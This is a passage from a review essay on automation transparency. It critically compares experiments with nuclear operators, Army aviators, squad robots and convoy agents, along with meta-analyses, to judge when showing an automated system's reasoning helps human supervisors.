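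*The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) indirectly supports this explanation with results from a different task. It reports that transparency improved the accuracy of automation use only among people who were better at controlling their attention. If using the extra information takes attention, a busy operator will have less to spare for it. But a difference between individuals doesn't show what happened to the nuclear crews.

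The third candidate is *display placement*. Van de Merwe and colleagues think the separate displays may have drawn operators' attention. In the component experiments, much of the information appeared beside the equipment, so an operator could check the automation and the plant in one look. However, those experiments also included some dedicated displays, so a separate display can't always be harmful.

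The experiment with 34 navigators is some evidence against blaming poor awareness on the type of automation alone. The ship's system planned whole manoeuvres, yet the navigators' awareness improved when the radar display showed its reasoning. But they had no moving traffic to follow while they read the display, so they mostly avoided the problem of divided attention.

Some combination of divided attention and placement therefore seems the most likely explanation. To separate the possible explanations, researchers would need to test both types of automation on both types of display. If integrated displays helped crews supervise a whole procedure, placement would be the main problem. If crews still missed deviations, designers would have to reduce what crews need to watch, because rearranging it would not be enough.

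### Pilots who share tasks with automation

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a US Army study, tested an additional panel on 24 Army aviators who were already doing four tasks at once on a computer. They responded to warning lights, tuned radios, kept a moving circle on a target and managed fuel. The aviators averaged about 2,600 flight hours, but the tasks were much simpler than flying.

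Software estimated each aviator's workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate rose too high, automation could take over a task, and when it fell too low, the aviator could get the task back. The automation was designed to be imperfect, with a target score of 80% on most tasks.

The *transparent* display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching automation on and off. The panel also let aviators adjust to some extent how the system made its decisions, so it gave them some control as well as information. The *opaque* display had no such panel, only switches showing which tasks were automated. Vogl and colleagues combined each display with two kinds of handover. In a *voluntary* handover, a switch changed colour to suggest the handover, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In a *forced* handover, the system made it automatically. Every aviator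 completed a ten-minute session with each of the four combinations.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload and made people worse at multitasking, monitoring the lights and predicting what would happen. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers as the default for Army aircraft. Most of the averages in their results contradict this conclusion. In the table, a higher score is better for everything except workload.

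| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio task | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload rating (NASA-TLX) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

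Multitasking, projection and monitoring of the lights were significantly better with the transparent display. Of the measures in the table, only comprehension was significantly worse. Aviators also looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks significantly less often, which Vogl and colleagues count as a sign of poorer awareness. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays.

The disagreement may come from a sign error. Before combining their measures, Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher numbers would always mean more workload. A multitasking score of 0.83 became −0.83, which is lower than −0.62, so it should count as less workload. But their written interpretation treats the transparent display's scores as the worse ones. The projection result is less certain because they scored some answers by their deviation from the true value,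 so a high number could mean a bad answer. However, they state that higher awareness scores are better, and by that rule the transparent display more than doubled the average projection score.

Unless the published averages are wrong, the study gives no good reason to hide information from pilots by default. It also counts against a simple version of the divided-attention explanation, because people with four tasks performed better with an extra panel. However, the panel was on the same screen as the tasks and, unlike a list of steps in a reactor start-up, it described the pilot's own workload, which may have helped them plan their effort.

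The case for voluntary handovers is stronger. Aviators did much better on the radio task and the comprehension questions when they chose the change themselves. Memory may explain part of the comprehension result, though, because one question was about which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and people are more likely to remember a switch they pressed themselves.

Voluntary handover also scored better on the combined measure of trust, while transparency had no significant effect. The measure was based partly on how little people looked at tasks the automation was handling. With forced handovers and the transparent display, aviators spent 33% of their viewing time on the fuel task while it was automated, compared with 14% when handovers were voluntary. Vogl and colleagues regard less looking as better-calibrated trust. But if the automation is right only about 80% of the time,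 someone who rarely looks at it may be supervising it badly.

### A robot that moves with soldiers

Monitoring should be easier when the person has no controls to operate. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a simulated ground robot that accompanies soldiers on foot. Participants watched an icon of the robot move along a set path and answered questions about its activities, but could not correct it.

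The 45 students were in three groups:

- **Group 1** saw the robot's current status.
- **Group 2** also saw the areas that would help or hinder the robot, which gave a reason for its behaviour.
- **Group 3** also saw the robot's predicted status and the uncertainty in the predictions.

Neither situation awareness nor workload differed significantly between the groups. On one of the trust questionnaires, trust rose from the start to the end of the experiment only in Group 2.

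With about 15 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around one standard deviation, so it may have missed a useful improvement in awareness. Uncertainty information may have stopped trust from rising in Group 3, which could be the right response if the robot really was uncertain. But participants never had to decide whether to rely on the robot, so we can't tell which group's trust was more appropriate.

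Later experiments on the squad robot had mixed results. In one, a fuller display helped people understand and anticipate the robot, but van de Merwe and colleagues report that people also looked at the display for longer. In another, showing people the factors behind the robot's decisions did not improve their awareness. Skraaning and colleagues describe the favourable effects as small.

Extra time spent looking at a more transparent display could draw a soldier's attention away from the surroundings on patrol. Participants in the experiments had a second task, watching the surroundings for threats, and there was little evidence that transparency affected how accurately they detected targets. This is somewhat reassuring, but spotting simulated threats on a screen is a weak test of whether a soldier should be reading a display on patrol.

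### When extra reasoning made people agree

In a study by Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles with help from RoboLeader, a route-planning agent. RoboLeader sometimes suggested leaving the main route, and participants could reject the suggestion if they disagreed. Some suggestions were wrong, and the researchers counted accepting one of these as a sign of complacency.

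Two separate experiments compared three amounts of agent reasoning. In the first, the convoy experiment, the map showed possible dangers on the current route but nothing about the alternative. Seeing the agent's reasons made people accept fewer bad suggestions, but not when the display also showed the age of the report behind the suggestion. The reasons did not slow people down or raise their workload. With the age added, people's trust matched the agent's reliability less well.

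Wright and colleagues attribute the loss to ambiguity. Suppose RoboLeader recommends a detour because of a report of enemy activity that is several hours old. The operator can't tell from the report's age whether the activity has ended or the danger is just as great, so the easiest response is to let the agent decide.

This fits the results, but the most detailed display was also the only one that showed the age, so people may have coped badly with more information. A better test would replace the age with an equally long but unambiguous item. If complacency still rose, the amount of information would be the cause.

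In the second experiment, participants could see the dangers on both routes. Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, reports that access to the agent's reasoning now made little difference to complacency. This makes sense because people could compare the routes themselves and needed the agent's reasons less. Adding the age of the information again appeared to encourage complacency, and people decided faster, probably because they had stopped weighing the evidence.

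Wright compared the two experiments and found that people rejected more suggestions when they knew about both routes, whatever the agent disclosed. They also trusted the agent less and found it less usable. But knowing about the second route changed neither complacency nor trust for people who had the reasons without the age. Independent information may therefore be most valuable when the agent's explanation is missing or confusing.

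For the self-steering ship, this suggests that the display should show what the age of a radar contact means. If it shows only "Last detected 40 seconds ago", the supervisor has to estimate how far the other vessel could have moved. A circle on the chart would show the vessel's possible positions directly.

### Seventeen experiments side by side

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed several of these results together with the experiments on recommendations. They searched three databases for peer-reviewed work published between 2000 and January 2021 and found 1,714 results, or 1,575 after removing duplicates. After checking titles and abstracts, they read 59 papers in full. Of these, 17 (11 from journals and 6 from conferences) met the criteria of comparing degrees of transparency in a safety-critical setting and measuring awareness, workload or performance.

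More than half of the work was military. The oldest paper dates from 2014, although engineers had discussed the idea for much longer.

They grouped the studies by what the person had to do:

| Task | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to proposals | 6 | One study, in which two measures disagreed | No change | Better judgement of proposals in three studies, no effect in one; mixed results for speed |
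| Supervising and intervening | 5 | Better in some studies, unchanged in others | Mostly lower, but higher with one robot | Mostly better, but worse detection in the third nuclear experiment |
| Monitoring only | 6 | Better in one squad-robot study, otherwise mostly unchanged | Lower with an automated fighter escort, otherwise little change | Almost no data |

Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency looks promising for the first two tasks, usually without increasing workload, but that its value for monitoring is unclear.

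The conclusion about supervision has a narrow basis. The clearest benefits come from the first two nuclear experiments, by one team, and two drone studies, by another. One of these teams also produced the main counterexample. In the drone studies, the aircraft gave operators either a display of their past, present and planned flight paths or a plain-language description of what they could and could not do by themselves. Operators' awareness improved and their workload fell.

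The unfavourable robot study is easier to explain. Participants had to put a simple robot back on its track whenever it strayed. The extra text raised their reported workload without improving awareness or performance. In such a simple task, a person can see the robot leave the track and does not need to know why.

The cell for monitoring performance is empty because the task did not let participants intervene, which left no performance to measure except on a secondary task. These experiments therefore can't show that transparency is useless to someone who watches for hours and must then take over, as a ship's supervisor may have to.

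The review also has more general limits. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the 17 studies used participants without expertise in the work, typically students. Four used people with relevant experience (nuclear operators in one, airline pilots in another and car drivers in two), and the remaining study's participants are unspecified. Some papers gave so few statistics that van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate a pooled effect, so they compared the directions of the results instead, a count that gives a tiny study as much weight as a large one.

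The review also excluded technical reports, the form in which Boyce and colleagues published their mostly negative findings. Because experiments that find an effect are easier to publish in journals, the review may make transparency look somewhat better than it is.

### What the pooled effects add

The 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and co-workers, including the psychologist Christopher Wickens, calculated averages across studies. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports the main figures. They are standardised effect sizes, presumably in standard deviations, and a negative value for errors means fewer mistakes.

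| Effect of more transparency on | All tasks | Routine operation | Automation failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

The reduction in errors is less than half as large when the automation fails, which is when a supervisor matters most. Similarly, people in the vehicle-selection studies improved more reliably at accepting good advice than at rejecting bad advice.

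The effect on dependence is more worrying. People relied more on transparent automation both when it worked and when it failed, but the increase was about four times as large when it failed. Ideally, transparency would reveal the failure and people would rely on the automation less. Errors still decreased, so the extra dependence can't have been entirely harmful. The estimates for errors and dependence may also come from different studies. Even so, designers should not take a rise in trust or use as evidence that a display helps people catch mistakes.

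Short's own experiments show how much the setting can matter. In two samples of 208 and 163 people, participants used an automated snowfall forecast, with or without the raw data behind it, to decide whether to close a school. They trusted the forecast highly either way. The raw data tended to help more when the forecast was less reliable, as one might expect with more errors to find.

A second meta-analysis was much less favourable. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, part of a 2023 doctoral project at the University of Toronto, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that the average effect is zero, because with ten studies whose results vary, the uncertainty around the average can easily include both no benefit and a large one.

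Both analyses can therefore be right about the studies they contain, because their results depend on which experiments they include and what they count as performance. The nuclear programme alone could show a benefit if the analyst picked response times from the component experiments, or a loss if the analyst picked missed deviations from the procedure experiment. For a new control room, the one or two experiments that resemble it most are probably more informative than an average across such different systems.

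### Which differences between tasks hold up

The best-supported difference is that transparency seems to reduce errors less when automation fails than during routine operation. Both the pooled effects and the repeated experiments on vehicle selection point this way. A single large experiment in which the same people supervised both working and failing automation with different displays would still be useful.

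It is less clear that transparency works better for judging proposals than for supervising. More studies of proposals had favourable results, but no study in the review gave the same people the same display and varied only whether the system waited for approval. The difference in results could therefore come from the task or from anything else that differed between the studies, including the equipment and the participants' expertise. Participants ranged from students choosing between two vehicles to licensed crews starting a reactor.

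The evidence for a difference between component automation and automation that runs whole procedures comes from one research programme, and only one of its experiments tested whole procedures. That experiment's participants and simulator were unusually realistic, so it deserves more weight than most single experiments. It is a good reason to test whether supervisors notice trouble in the ship or plant itself, as well as whether they understand the automation, but it is not enough to conclude that transparency fails for every system that acts on its own.

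The evidence that voluntary handover is better than forced handover comes from one study of 24 aviators. The claim that ambiguous reasoning encourages complacency rests on two experiments, both with the same agent and the same kind of ambiguous information. Both findings make practical sense, but a designer relying on either would be wise to test it again with the actual system. In an emergency, for example, waiting for a supervisor to approve a handover could do more harm than the loss of awareness it prevents.
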